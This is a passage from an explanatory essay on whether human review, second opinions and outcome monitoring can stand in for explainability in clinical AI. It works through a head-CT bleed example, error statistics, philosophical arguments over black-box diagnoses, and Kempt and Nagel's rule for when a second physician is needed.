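# Can second opinions, human review and outcome monitoring replace explainability in clinical AI?

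## What explanations, second opinions and outcome monitoring are for

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, listen in on emergency calls and estimate a patient's risk of disease. Many of these systems learn from large numbers of past cases and give answers without reasons that a doctor could check. Some researchers think medicine should not rely on such systems unless they come with explanations. Others think different safeguards can replace explanations: a clinician who checks the output, an independent second opinion, or a running count of how often the system is right.

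A man comes to an emergency department with a headache after a fall and has a CT scan of his head. The radiologist reads the scan as normal, but an AI system flags bleeding in the brain on the same scan without explaining why. If there is a bleed and nobody acts, the man may suffer permanent brain damage, but if there is no bleed and the staff act on the flag, he will have more tests and a night in hospital that he didn't need.

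### Black boxes, scoring rules and heat maps

A black box is a system whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) writes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. The head-scan system could be a black box for both reasons, and publishing its code would remove only the secrecy. Explainability is the degree to which someone can tell a person why a system produced a particular output ("local" explainability) or how it works in general ("global").

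One route to explainability is to build a model that people can read from the start, which researchers call interpretable by design. A short scoring rule is the plainest example. The 2HELPS2B score estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients whose brain activity doctors are recording with electrodes. Researchers built it by machine learning from 5,427 long recordings, according to *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring*. A patient gets two points for a certain kind of brief rhythmic discharge and one point for each of five other findings, among them an earlier seizure. The total gives the risk:

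| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure risk | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

A doctor who sees a score of 3 can name the findings behind it, check each one against the recording, and correct the total if one is wrong. Rudin describes how an algorithm can produce such scoring rules by searching for whole-number points that minimise the error on past patients plus a penalty for every item in the rule. With the penalty at 0.01, the algorithm keeps an item only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

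The rule is readable partly because a human has already turned the recording into yes-or-no findings. A CT scan consists of brightness values, and a short rule about individual pixels would be meaningless. Rudin grants this, and for images she points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures and add up the similarities, using bird identification as her worked example. The user sees the same comparisons that the network uses to compute its answer.

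The other route leaves the black box unchanged and adds a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its answer. In imaging this is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map. Grad-CAM, a common technique, works backwards from the answer to one of the network's last layers to estimate how strongly each region of the image contributed. It then colours the image, with red for the regions that had the most influence. On the man's scan it might put a red patch near the left temple.

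A patch like that shows where the model is looking but not what it does there. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog has essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The method also draws a map whether or not the model's answer is right. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, prints heat maps for five chest X-rays that the model correctly called abnormal and five that it wrongly called abnormal. The map may also misrepresent the model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, calls an explanation faithful if it marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Readers cannot establish that by looking at the map, since earlier experiments found that some methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters.

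### Five jobs for an explanation

People who call for explanations want them for at least five purposes: catching an error in an individual case, finding a systematic fault, giving the patient reasons, giving the clinician new insights, and settling responsibility. The first four are based on the list in *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022). Responsibility comes from the ethical papers reviewed in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024).

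For the man in the emergency department, the first purpose of an explanation is to catch an error. The radiologist looks again at the spot under the red patch. She may find a harmless calcium deposit, which can look as bright on CT as fresh blood, or a thin rim of blood that she had missed. Without the patch, she would know only that something in the scan had triggered the alarm. Dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency line had a similar problem with a system that listens to calls and displays an alert if it detects a cardiac arrest. The alert did not show which part of the conversation had triggered it. On recorded calls, the system alone found more of the arrests than dispatchers had, and did so faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise a significantly larger share of arrests than those who did not. Amann and colleagues suspect that dispatchers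 lacked trust in the system because of its frequent false alarms and missing explanations. The trial cannot separate these two causes, and Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that nobody has studied why the dispatchers ignored the alerts.

A systematic fault is an error that recurs for a whole class of patients. If the head-scan system had learned to react to a streak that one scanner leaves on its images, a single heat map would hardly reveal this, but a few dozen that mark the same streak in red might. When clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, they saw the model attending to image artefacts in nine of them. Checking only the model's answers would have missed this, because it had classified all 100 images correctly.

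The best-known fault of this kind occurred in a neural network that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death without using images. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) retells the case. The network gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had treated patients with asthma more intensively, so more of them survived, and the network learned the link between asthma and survival but not the reason for it. If a hospital had used those predictions to decide whom to admit, it would have sent home some of the patients most at risk.

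The patient also has a claim to an explanation. If the hospital keeps him overnight after a doctor has called his scan normal, he will ask why, and "the computer flagged it" doesn't explain what may be wrong with his head. He may have to agree to a further scan with contrast dye or to a lumbar puncture. Several papers in Freyer and colleagues' review argue that patients and doctors cannot properly share such decisions unless they understand the recommendation.

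Responsibility becomes a pressing question when something goes wrong. Suppose the radiologist stood by her reading and the man was bleeding after all. If a colleague had disagreed with her, they could have discussed their reasons, and the file would show why one view prevailed. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a black box allows no such exchange. In their view, the physician must either follow an output she cannot confirm or reject it without being able to say what was wrong with it, and the burden of proof falls on her either way.

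Two experiments suggest that disagreeing with an AI can count against a doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a scenario with a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. When both had missed the bleed and participants were told how often the AI's all-clears prove wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a case about a chemotherapy dose, German physicians and laypeople in Germany and the United States rated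 a doctor as less reasonable for rejecting an AI's advice than for accepting it when the advice matched standard care. The cases were invented, and neither experiment varied whether the AI gave reasons, so they don't show whether an explanation would have helped the doctor.

Teaching clinicians is the use of explanations that gets the least attention. If an explanation leads a radiologist to a faint sign of bleeding that she did not know to look for, she may recognise it in a later patient without help, whereas a flag with no explanation can correct only the current reading.

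### Three safeguards and when each acts

In human review, a clinician checks the AI's output for one patient before the decision is made, and may overrule it. Clinicians usually see the output before they assess the case. In the opening case, human review takes place if the radiologist goes back to the scan after the flag appears. It matters whether she had already read the scan, because the flag cannot influence a reading made before it appeared. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, worry that a physician who sees the machine's diagnosis first could construct her own to fit it. The wider tendency to accept a machine's advice in place of one's own judgement is called automation bias.

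The order of the readings may also affect blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports an experiment with 282 mock jurors on a case almost identical to the opening one. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% if she read it both before and after. The two versions differ in the number of readings as well as their order, so the result does not isolate the value of an independent first look.

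A second opinion is an assessment of the same case by a person or system that does not know the first assessment. The AI in the opening case gives a second opinion by this definition, provided it never received the radiologist's report. Kempt and Nagel classify second opinions by who initiates them.

- The patient may ask. The man's family takes the scan to another hospital, typically after the first doctor has proposed a diagnosis or a treatment.
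- The physician may ask. The radiologist, unsure of a shadow, turns to a colleague who specialises in brain imaging, usually informally and before she signs her report.
- Routine may require it. In double reading, two clinicians assess every case whether or not anyone has doubts. Kempt and Nagel's example is breast screening in Germany, where an expert automatically checks the first physician's diagnosis. They put case conferences, in which specialists from several fields discuss one patient, under the same heading.

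Not all of these meet the strict definition, because some are not independent. A colleague who reviews a radiologist's proposed diagnosis already knows what she thinks, and the members of a conference hear one another's views. But these arrangements let physicians exchange reasons, which Kempt and Nagel value for responsibility. Kempt and Nagel would accept a matching AI diagnosis as confirmation and call in a second physician only when the AI's diagnosis contradicts the first physician's.

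In outcome monitoring, the hospital compares the outputs of a system already in use with what later proves true of the patients, over hundreds or thousands of cases. This comes too late to help the man with the headache, but it can reveal that a system does worse in the clinic than it did in the laboratory. Theunissen and Browning cite Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was roughly 90% accurate on well-lit, centred photographs but performed far worse on the blurred and badly lit ones that real clinics produced. It could not read some of those at all. The two authors want the institutions that deploy such systems to be accountable for the systems' accuracy over time and to have set procedures for auditing them.

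### Counting errors

All of this depends on knowing who was right, which is judged against a reference standard, the best available finding of what the patient had, such as a biopsy. For a suspected bleed, it might be a later scan and the course of the illness. Suppose 100 patients have head scans and the reference standard shows that 10 of them had a bleed.

| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
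| AI flags the scan | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| AI clears the scan | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the system correctly flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, here 81 of 90, also 90%. A radiologist looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct, here 9 of 18, or 50%. The figure that swayed the mock jurors, the share of all-clears that are wrong, is 1 in 82.

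Positive predictive value falls as the disease gets rarer, even if the system stays the same. With 10 bleeds among 1,000 patients, the AI would still flag 9 of them, but it would also flag 99 of the 990 other patients, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls to Copenhagen's emergency line, and dispatchers recognise about three-quarters of them. On recorded calls, an AI system recognised more of the arrests than the dispatchers did, but its specificity was slightly lower and a larger share of its alarms were false.

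These figures describe each reader separately. How much the radiologist's "normal" should lower confidence in the AI's flag also depends on whether the two tend to make mistakes on the same patients. In the Copenhagen trial, the system missed fewer patients than the dispatchers did, but the dispatchers had missed those patients too.

The figures are also only as reliable as the reference standard used to calculate them. If the hospital orders a second scan only for patients the AI flagged, it may never find the one missed bleed among the 82 cleared patients, and the sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

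### What "replace" can mean

The claim that a safeguard can replace an explanation has at least two meanings. It may mean that the safeguard does the same job, for instance that a second radiologist would catch the errors that a heat map would have helped the first one catch. Testing this requires comparing the safeguard directly with the explanation, one job at a time. It may also mean that the safeguard does enough of the job to make the remaining risk acceptable. In that case, someone has to say how many missed bleeds are acceptable, and to whom.

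Or it may mean that the safeguard satisfies the law. Freyer and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as requiring medical systems to be interpretable by design or to come with post hoc explanations. Amann and colleagues report that an expert group advising the European Commission had taken a looser view in its ethics guidelines. The group considered explainability useful but not necessary, as long as developers of unexplained systems provide other kinds of transparency. When the EU's earlier data protection law calls for an explanation of an automated decision, Rudin finds it unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

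## Arguments about whether an AI diagnosis needs an explanation

Philosophers, clinicians and computer scientists disagree about whether a hospital may act on an AI diagnosis that comes without an explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on the subject and found no consensus, and no shift towards either side over the six years the papers covered. The papers often mentioned the philosopher Alex John London, who put proven accuracy above explainability in 2019, and Luciano Floridi, who wanted explainability to join autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice as a fifth principle of medical ethics. Blackman and Veerapen side mostly with London. They think that arguments from fairness and fundamental rights rule out black boxes that decide alone, but they find no convincing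 argument that a system needs explanations when a clinician makes the decision.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London's argument starts from drugs:

1. Doctors are right to prescribe drugs such as lithium, although nobody can fully explain how they work, because trials have shown that they do.
2. Researchers can test a black box as strictly as they test a drug.
3. So doctors may rely on a black box that has passed such tests, even if nobody can explain its outputs.

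London also thinks that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. And if a hospital picks a less accurate system because its workings are easier to explain, some patients will have missed diagnoses or needless tests as a result.

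Critics reply that a trial is weaker evidence for an AI than for a drug. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in the next, but an AI may do worse at a nearby hospital because the scanners or patients differ. The usual example is Google's eye-screening system, which struggled with photographs taken in real clinics. But this is a reason to test a system in each hospital that plans to use it, which London can accept without requiring explanations.

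Another reply is that a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium without knowing how it works still knows which facts about the patient made her choose it. She can decide against it if the trials included hardly anyone of his age or ethnicity. If a black box recommends the drug, she doesn't know which facts led to the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can still compare the patient with the people in the system's training data. That works for characteristics a developer can list, such as age and ethnicity, but not for something nobody thought to record, such as a streak that one scanner leaves on its images.

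Some authors have called the preference for explainable but less accurate systems a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* rejects the charge on practical grounds. It argues that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, which would give designers a reason to build the system clinicians will use.

### Grounds for trusting an output nobody can explain

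Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, supply the theory of knowledge that London's argument needs. In their view, a physician is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She can have good evidence of this without seeing inside the process. So she can be justified in believing a diagnosis that nobody can explain. They call this position computational reliabilism, and they take four kinds of evidence, or reliability indicators, from earlier work on computer simulations:

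- Verification and validation. Verification means comparing the system's answers with known solutions, and validation means comparing them with experimental data. For the head-scan system, developers could use scans of patients whose later course showed whether they had a bleed.
- Robustness analysis. Developers check whether a result reflects a real feature of the problem or is an artefact of the way they built the model. If a flag disappears when they retrain the same network from a different random starting point, they have reason to suspect an artefact.
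- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. This is the track record of the methods that developers use to design, code and run such systems.
- Expert knowledge. Specialists judge the system and its results against what they know of medicine and of their own hospital.

Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge, partly because a system can be more reliable in one hospital than in another. They cite Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

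They also propose transparency as an indicator, but their position on it is unstable. They say that reliabilism does not require transparency, yet they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. If it is necessary, the other four indicators can't establish reliability on their own, and a completely opaque system can never be shown to be reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list the use of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency among the worries that several reviewers shared.

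Reliability across all patients also doesn't make every kind of output reliable. The head-scan system is right for nine in ten patients, but only half of its flags were correct, so a radiologist would be wrong to trust a flag because of the overall figure. To correct that mistake, she would need to know the share of correct flags at her own hospital, which an explanation of how the network works would not give her.

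Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a justified belief settles what to do. Suppose an AI reliably predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One physician gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and put safety first. They disagree about which risk is worse, and would still disagree if they knew how the AI had made its prediction.

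Theunissen and Browning regard computational reliabilism as essential but think it describes engineers' work in the laboratory better than the use of a system on a ward. They want to add an "institutional explanation", in which the institution that builds or deploys a system tells clinicians what the system is for, how clinicians helped to design it, how the developers measured its accuracy and how they will keep checking it. Theunissen and Browning compare this with the consent form before an operation, which reassures patients only because they already trust the training, certification and peer oversight behind the surgeon.

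Their example of a useful institutional explanation involves a system that detects skin cancer. A dermatologist who knows that its training images came mostly from light-skinned people knows not to rely on it for a patient with dark skin, but she still doesn't know why it classified a particular mole as malignant.

### Explanations that lend false confidence

Other critics go further than London and think explaining a single output can make matters worse. If a post hoc explanation seems sensible, a clinician will trust the output more, even when the output is wrong or the explanation misrepresents the model.

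In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would rather base trust on rigorous testing across many different populations than on explanations such as heat maps. A heat map marks only a place on the image, so the clinician has to guess what the model found there, and she will tend to assume it was whatever she would have looked for herself. They call this the interpretability gap. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) report in *Critical Engagement* that the legal scholars Babic and Cohen doubt that explanations of this kind can guide action or support blame, because the explanations don't give the real reasons for a decision.

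Durán and Jongsma add that a heat map is itself the output of another opaque algorithm. Before the radiologist can learn from the map how the head-scan system works, she needs a reason to believe the map is accurate, and she can't get one from the map.

Defenders of explanations reply that a simplified picture of a neural network might help people understand it, as the ideal gas law helps them understand gases. The law treats gas molecules as points that don't attract one another, which is false, but it is still useful. Blackman and Veerapen accept this point, since all medical science involves simplification.

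But physicists know when the gas law fails, for instance at very high pressure, whereas radiologists usually have no guide to when heat maps fail. Researchers could in principle write one by testing an explanation method on models whose workings they already know and recording where it goes wrong. Durán and Jongsma would find it hard to object, because they hold that good test results can justify belief in the output of an opaque process.

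### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin shares the distrust of post hoc explanations but concludes that medicine should give up the black boxes. Her argument has four steps:

1. A post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. If it were, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. If some explanations are wrong, users can't rely on any of them, or on the model they are meant to explain.
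3. Developers can usually build an interpretable model that is about as accurate.
4. So for high-stakes decisions they should build that model and not try to explain a black box.

Most of the dispute is about accuracy. Blackman and Veerapen think that mathematics settles it. Take all the models that could perform a task. The interpretable ones are a subset of these, so the best interpretable model can't be better than the best model overall. If E(f) is the error of a model f, M is the set of all models and I is the subset that people can interpret, then

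min E(f) over I ≥ min E(f) over M.

They conclude that a demand for explainability has a cost in performance that is never negative and that it puts explanation ahead of performance.

The inequality is correct, but it allows the best interpretable model to be as accurate as the best model of any kind. It also compares the best possible models, which no hospital has. Developers choose a model using limited data, and the more freedom they have, the more easily they end up with one that fits the quirks of those data. Suppose an interpretable score is wrong about 8% of patients everywhere, while a neural network is wrong about 5% at the hospital that trained it and 11% elsewhere. The inequality still holds, but every other hospital would make fewer errors with the score.

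Rudin's defenders say that interpretable models may perform more stably in new settings. Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers can prevent overfitting in other ways, such as cross-validation, in which they withhold part of the data from training and test the model on it. But if all the scans come from a scanner that leaves a streak on its images, the withheld scans will have the streak too, and the test may not reveal that the model relies on it.

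The remaining objections are practical. Theunissen and Browning report London's view that interpretable models often take far longer to train, and Durán and Jongsma wonder whether restricting medicine to such models would defeat the purpose of using AI. Rudin's claim about accuracy may be true for one task, such as scoring seizure risk, but not for another, such as reading raw head scans.

### What a physician owes the patient

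A doctor may have good grounds for believing an output and still be unable to answer the patient's questions about it. Several authors in Blackman and Veerapen's review think that this alone rules out many uses of black boxes. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Physicians must treat patients effectively and with respect for their dignity and autonomy.
2. To do so, they must be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment.
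3. A physician who takes a diagnosis from a black box cannot explain it.
4. So physicians should not take diagnoses from black boxes.

Explanations also have practical value, because a patient who understands how the doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis is less likely to deny it and put off treatment.

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that once AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to follow them, even if the systems are black boxes. In their example, a system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. She can learn what side effects to expect, but not why the system predicts better results from this operation than from the alternatives.

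Opponents reply that informed consent has only ever required an account of risks and benefits, not of mechanisms. The leaflet in a packet of pills lists side effects without explaining the chemistry. By that standard, the woman's surgeon has done enough if she can say how similar patients fare with each treatment. But the surgeon has to decide which patients count as similar. If the system ranked the operation first because of the woman's age, the surgeon would look for different comparison cases than if it did so because of a gene variant.

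Even a faithful explanation may not give the patient a reason for the recommendation. Lim and colleagues describe an invented patient, Hal, for whom an AI recommends palliative care over chemotherapy. The explanation shows that the system gave great weight to Hal's liking for badminton. This may accurately describe the computation, but Hal can't learn from it why he should forgo chemotherapy. Lim and colleagues suggest that badminton may stand in for an active life, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what Hal values, though she would still have to find the medical reasons elsewhere.

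The argument also doesn't apply when the physician can confirm the diagnosis herself. If the radiologist looks again after the AI flags the scan and sees the bleed, she can show it to the man and explain it in her own words, even if she doesn't know how the network reached its result. The difficulty is greatest when the AI detects something that no doctor can see, which is also when it can help most.

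### Diagnoses without a known cause

Blackman and Veerapen defend black-box AI by comparing its diagnoses with two kinds that doctors already make. Doctors call a disease idiopathic when nobody knows its cause, and they make a diagnosis of exclusion by ruling out the other possibilities. Patients consent to treatment after both kinds of diagnosis, and Blackman and Veerapen found no literature that treats this as a problem for informed consent. They conclude that an unexplained AI diagnosis is no greater obstacle to informed consent, and they suspect critics of a double standard. They also cite an estimate that as many as two in three patients have some symptom for which doctors find no biomedical cause.

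The comparison confuses why the patient has the disease with why the doctor thinks he has it. Suppose the man's scan is normal, but a lumbar puncture shows high pressure around his brain and further tests find no cause. His doctor may diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension. She can't say why the pressure rose, but she can say why she thinks it is high, and a colleague could repeat the measurement. By contrast, if the AI is right that he has a bleed, the fall probably caused it, but nobody can say what in the scan points to one.

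A diagnosis of exclusion has grounds too, namely the list of tests that came back negative. If one test was unreliable, or if the doctor forgot a disease, a colleague can notice and object. So the comparison shows that patients can consent to treatment without knowing what caused their illness, but not that patients or doctors can do without grounds for the diagnosis.

The AI's flag is more like a hunch. Lim and colleagues describe a nurse who senses that a patient with breathing trouble is going into cardiac arrest but can't say why. A sensible colleague would check the patient at once rather than ignore her or take her word as final. If the hospital treated the AI's flag the same way, it would recheck the man's scan or scan him again before considering surgery.

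Durán and Jongsma compare black-box AI with MRI scanners, which physicians use without fully understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen reject this comparison because the radiologists who interpret the images do understand the physics. They compare black boxes with clinical guidelines instead. About half of guideline recommendations rest only on expert opinion, and doctors consult guidelines without feeling bound to follow them. But a doctor can read in a guideline which patients it covers, so she can tell when it doesn't apply to her patient.

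Blackman and Veerapen defend black boxes mainly by arguing that an AI output is one piece of evidence among several and that the clinician remains free to overrule it. The clinician would lose much of that freedom if Bjerring and Busch are right that she ought to follow the more accurate system.

### Reasons that improve a doctor's judgement

Most arguments for explanations appeal to what patients are owed, but Lim and colleagues focus on what doctors could gain. If a doctor can see how a system reached its recommendation, she can weigh its reasons against her own, and either learn something or spot a mistake. Lim and colleagues call this critical engagement. Doing it repeatedly should improve her judgement and so her patients' care, which gives hospitals a reason to prefer transparent systems.

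In their main example, a doctor plans one treatment and a transparent AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of this ethnicity more often have a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind. With a black box, she could have deferred to it and reached the same decision, but she would have learned nothing to use with the next patient. Or she could have kept to her own plan, despite knowing that the system is usually more accurate than she is.

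They also give a real case in which an AI that predicted outcomes after cardiac arrest linked them to creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in patients on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding who should receive that treatment.

A hospital might try to get the same benefit by having a language model write a plausible justification for each output of a black box. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled orator to defend all her decisions, good and bad. A listener who can't find the flaws in the speeches would do better to ignore them. A system's own reasoning is worth studying because it has a record of correct predictions, which a justification invented afterwards by another program lacks.

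Lim and colleagues make a modest argument for transparency. They say that gains in accuracy or efficiency may outweigh its value, and that in an emergency the benefit of examining reasons may not justify the time it takes. They count a black box as transparent only if its post hoc explanation closely matches the model, and they leave open whether any black box worth using can have such an explanation. So their argument supports Rudin's readable models more clearly than it supports heat maps. It also depends on clinicians reasoning better when they see explanations, and experiments on this have had mixed results.

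### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

Explanations may be most useful to an engineer who never meets the patient but checks many images for a fault in the system. Neural networks often learn shortcuts, which are features that accompany a disease in the training images but are medically unrelated to it.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on images from several American hospital systems. A network could identify almost perfectly which system an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common in images from one system, so a network could do well by identifying the hospital instead of detecting disease in the lungs. Heat maps showed that one clue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image.

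*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports the same kind of fault in systems for detecting COVID-19. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. The systems did very well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from elsewhere. Explanation methods showed that they relied partly on text markers and patient positioning.

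The best argument against relying on accuracy alone is that a system can be accurate for the wrong reasons. Testing it at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there, and DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts keep working in new hospitals. To detect those shortcuts, an auditor needs some way to find out what the network is using.

A well-known pneumonia network rated patients with asthma as low-risk. London's answer is that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, which for asthma patients was intensive. He argues that the mistake would have been to use those predictions to decide who needs that care, and that even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous if it had fuller data on treatment. He may be right about the remedy, but someone first had to notice the problem, and the network's accuracy gave nobody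 a reason to look for it.

Later research has found limits to explanation as an audit tool. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images and checked whether common explanation methods revealed them. The methods were of little use when the tester didn't already know what to look for, especially if the shortcut was something like a blurred background rather than a distinct object. Some methods also pointed to shortcuts that the model wasn't using.

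Race may be a cue that explanations fail to reveal. Lim and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI models could detect patients' race from X-rays and other medical images, although trained professionals could not. Body build, age and tissue density did not account for this ability. If a diagnostic system used such a signal, an auditor might see nothing suspicious on a heat map. She could still compare the system's error rates for patients of different races without any explanation of its diagnoses. Explainable models need this check too because, as Blackman and Veerapen point out, making a model explainable doesn't improve the data behind it.

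### Which job each argument concerns

| Argument | Job of an explanation that it concerns |
|---|---|
| London: proven accuracy is enough | Catching errors, by having fewer of them to catch |
| Durán and Jongsma: reliability can justify belief | Catching errors; settling responsibility, since they hold that doctors can answer for tools they don't fully understand |
| Theunissen and Browning: institutions should explain their systems | Finding systematic faults; settling responsibility |
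| Ghassemi and colleagues: post hoc explanations mislead | Catching an error in one case |
| Rudin: use models that people can read | Catching errors; finding systematic faults |
| Physicians owe patients reasons | Giving the patient reasons |
| Blackman and Veerapen: idiopathic diagnoses lack explanations too | Giving the patient reasons |
| Lim and colleagues: reasons improve judgement | Teaching the clinician; catching errors |
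| Shortcuts in chest X-ray models | Finding systematic faults |

Many of these positions are compatible. A more accurate system may miss fewer bleeds, as London wants, and still give the man in the emergency department no explanation of why he has to stay. Heat maps may mislead a radiologist about one scan and still help an engineer who looks at a hundred. The positions conflict most over whether explanations help a doctor catch an error in a single case. Lim and colleagues expect a system's reasons to improve her judgement, while Ghassemi and colleagues expect post hoc explanations to give her false confidence.

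## Arguments about who may give the second opinion

A hospital that uses an AI whose outputs are unexplained has to decide what a doctor should do when the AI contradicts her, and whether she may stop investigating when it agrees. Since 2021, ethicists and AI researchers have proposed answers that differ on whether the second opinion should come from the AI, another physician, another AI or many AIs at once, and on how much weight to give agreement between two of these.

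### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel want AI to take over routine second opinions without taking over responsibility. Under their rule of disagreement, a second physician is needed only if the AI contradicts the first, so the scan in the opening case would go to another radiologist. If the AI had also cleared the scan, no second physician would have been required and the man would have gone home.

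The rule covers only systems that reach a diagnosis of their own. An AI that measures a shadow on the scan gives the radiologist information, not a second opinion. The argument for the rule has four steps:

1. If an equally qualified colleague disagrees with a physician about the same evidence, she has to justify keeping her diagnosis. If the colleague agrees, she has no reason to think she is mistaken.
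2. Physicians can resolve a disagreement by giving each other reasons.
3. An AI can't take part in such an exchange. It offers no reasons of the kind a physician would, and hers don't change its output.
4. So a physician who disagrees with an AI needs another physician to settle the matter, and one who agrees with it doesn't.

The rule is meant to work without explanations because the physician never needs the AI to justify its diagnosis. If its diagnosis matches hers, she treats it as a reliable tool. If it differs, she and another person debate the diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a diagnosis and dies before he can say why. The physician shouldn't simply adopt his view, because he can no longer answer for it.

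Kempt and Nagel doubt that better explanations would make the AI a full partner. Methods such as LIME estimate which features of a case most influenced an output. Kempt and Nagel grant that this comes close to giving reasons, but the physician has to interpret those features using her own assumptions. They also oppose letting her adjust the system's settings until its answer makes sense to her, since she could end up with a machine that only repeats her opinion. To stop her from consulting the AI before she has made up her mind, they suggest a system that responds only after she has given her own diagnosis.

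The rule is better at settling who is responsible than who is right. Kempt and Nagel say that without reasons, a disagreement is "merely decided in favour of one side" rather than resolved. Suppose the second radiologist also reads the man's scan as normal. The two radiologists have outvoted the AI, but neither knows why it flagged the scan, and both may have missed the same thin rim of blood. By Kempt and Nagel's own standard, the radiologists' disagreement with the AI remains unresolved.

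It is also unclear how much work the rule would save. If a radiologist and the AI each had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and made their errors independently, they would disagree on 18 of every 100 scans. A hospital where two radiologists now read every scan would save 82 second readings per 100 scans. In a hospital where radiologists now ask for help with five scans in 100, the rule would increase second readings from five to 18. Kempt and Nagel accept that keeping physicians involved gives up some of the AI's speed. They would relax the rule where no doctor is available, because a patient's need for any diagnosis then outweighs the worry about responsibility.

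### Whether physicians really exchange reasons

The argument for the rule depends on a second opinion being a conversation, which it often isn't. A patient may take his scan to another hospital and get a second report from a doctor who never speaks to the first. A radiologist who asks a specialist about a shadow may accept the answer because it came from a specialist. If hospitals accept second opinions like these from humans, an AI's inability to give reasons can't be enough to disqualify it.

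Kempt and Nagel think a good track record is only a general argument for trusting someone and doesn't settle a particular disagreement. They could also reply that the specialist would give his reasons if the radiologist asked. This reply is stronger on responsibility than on catching errors. If the man sues, the specialist can explain his reading months later, which the AI cannot do. But reasons that nobody asked for at the time couldn't have helped the radiologist notice her mistake.

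### Agreement without reasons

Most criticism of the rule concerns cases of agreement, where it requires nothing. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) reject the idea that only disagreement calls for justification. Two physicians may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and they can't know whether this has happened without comparing their reasons. If the radiologist sees a bleed near the left temple and the AI flags the scan because of a streak on the right, their answers match, but the AI hasn't confirmed her finding.

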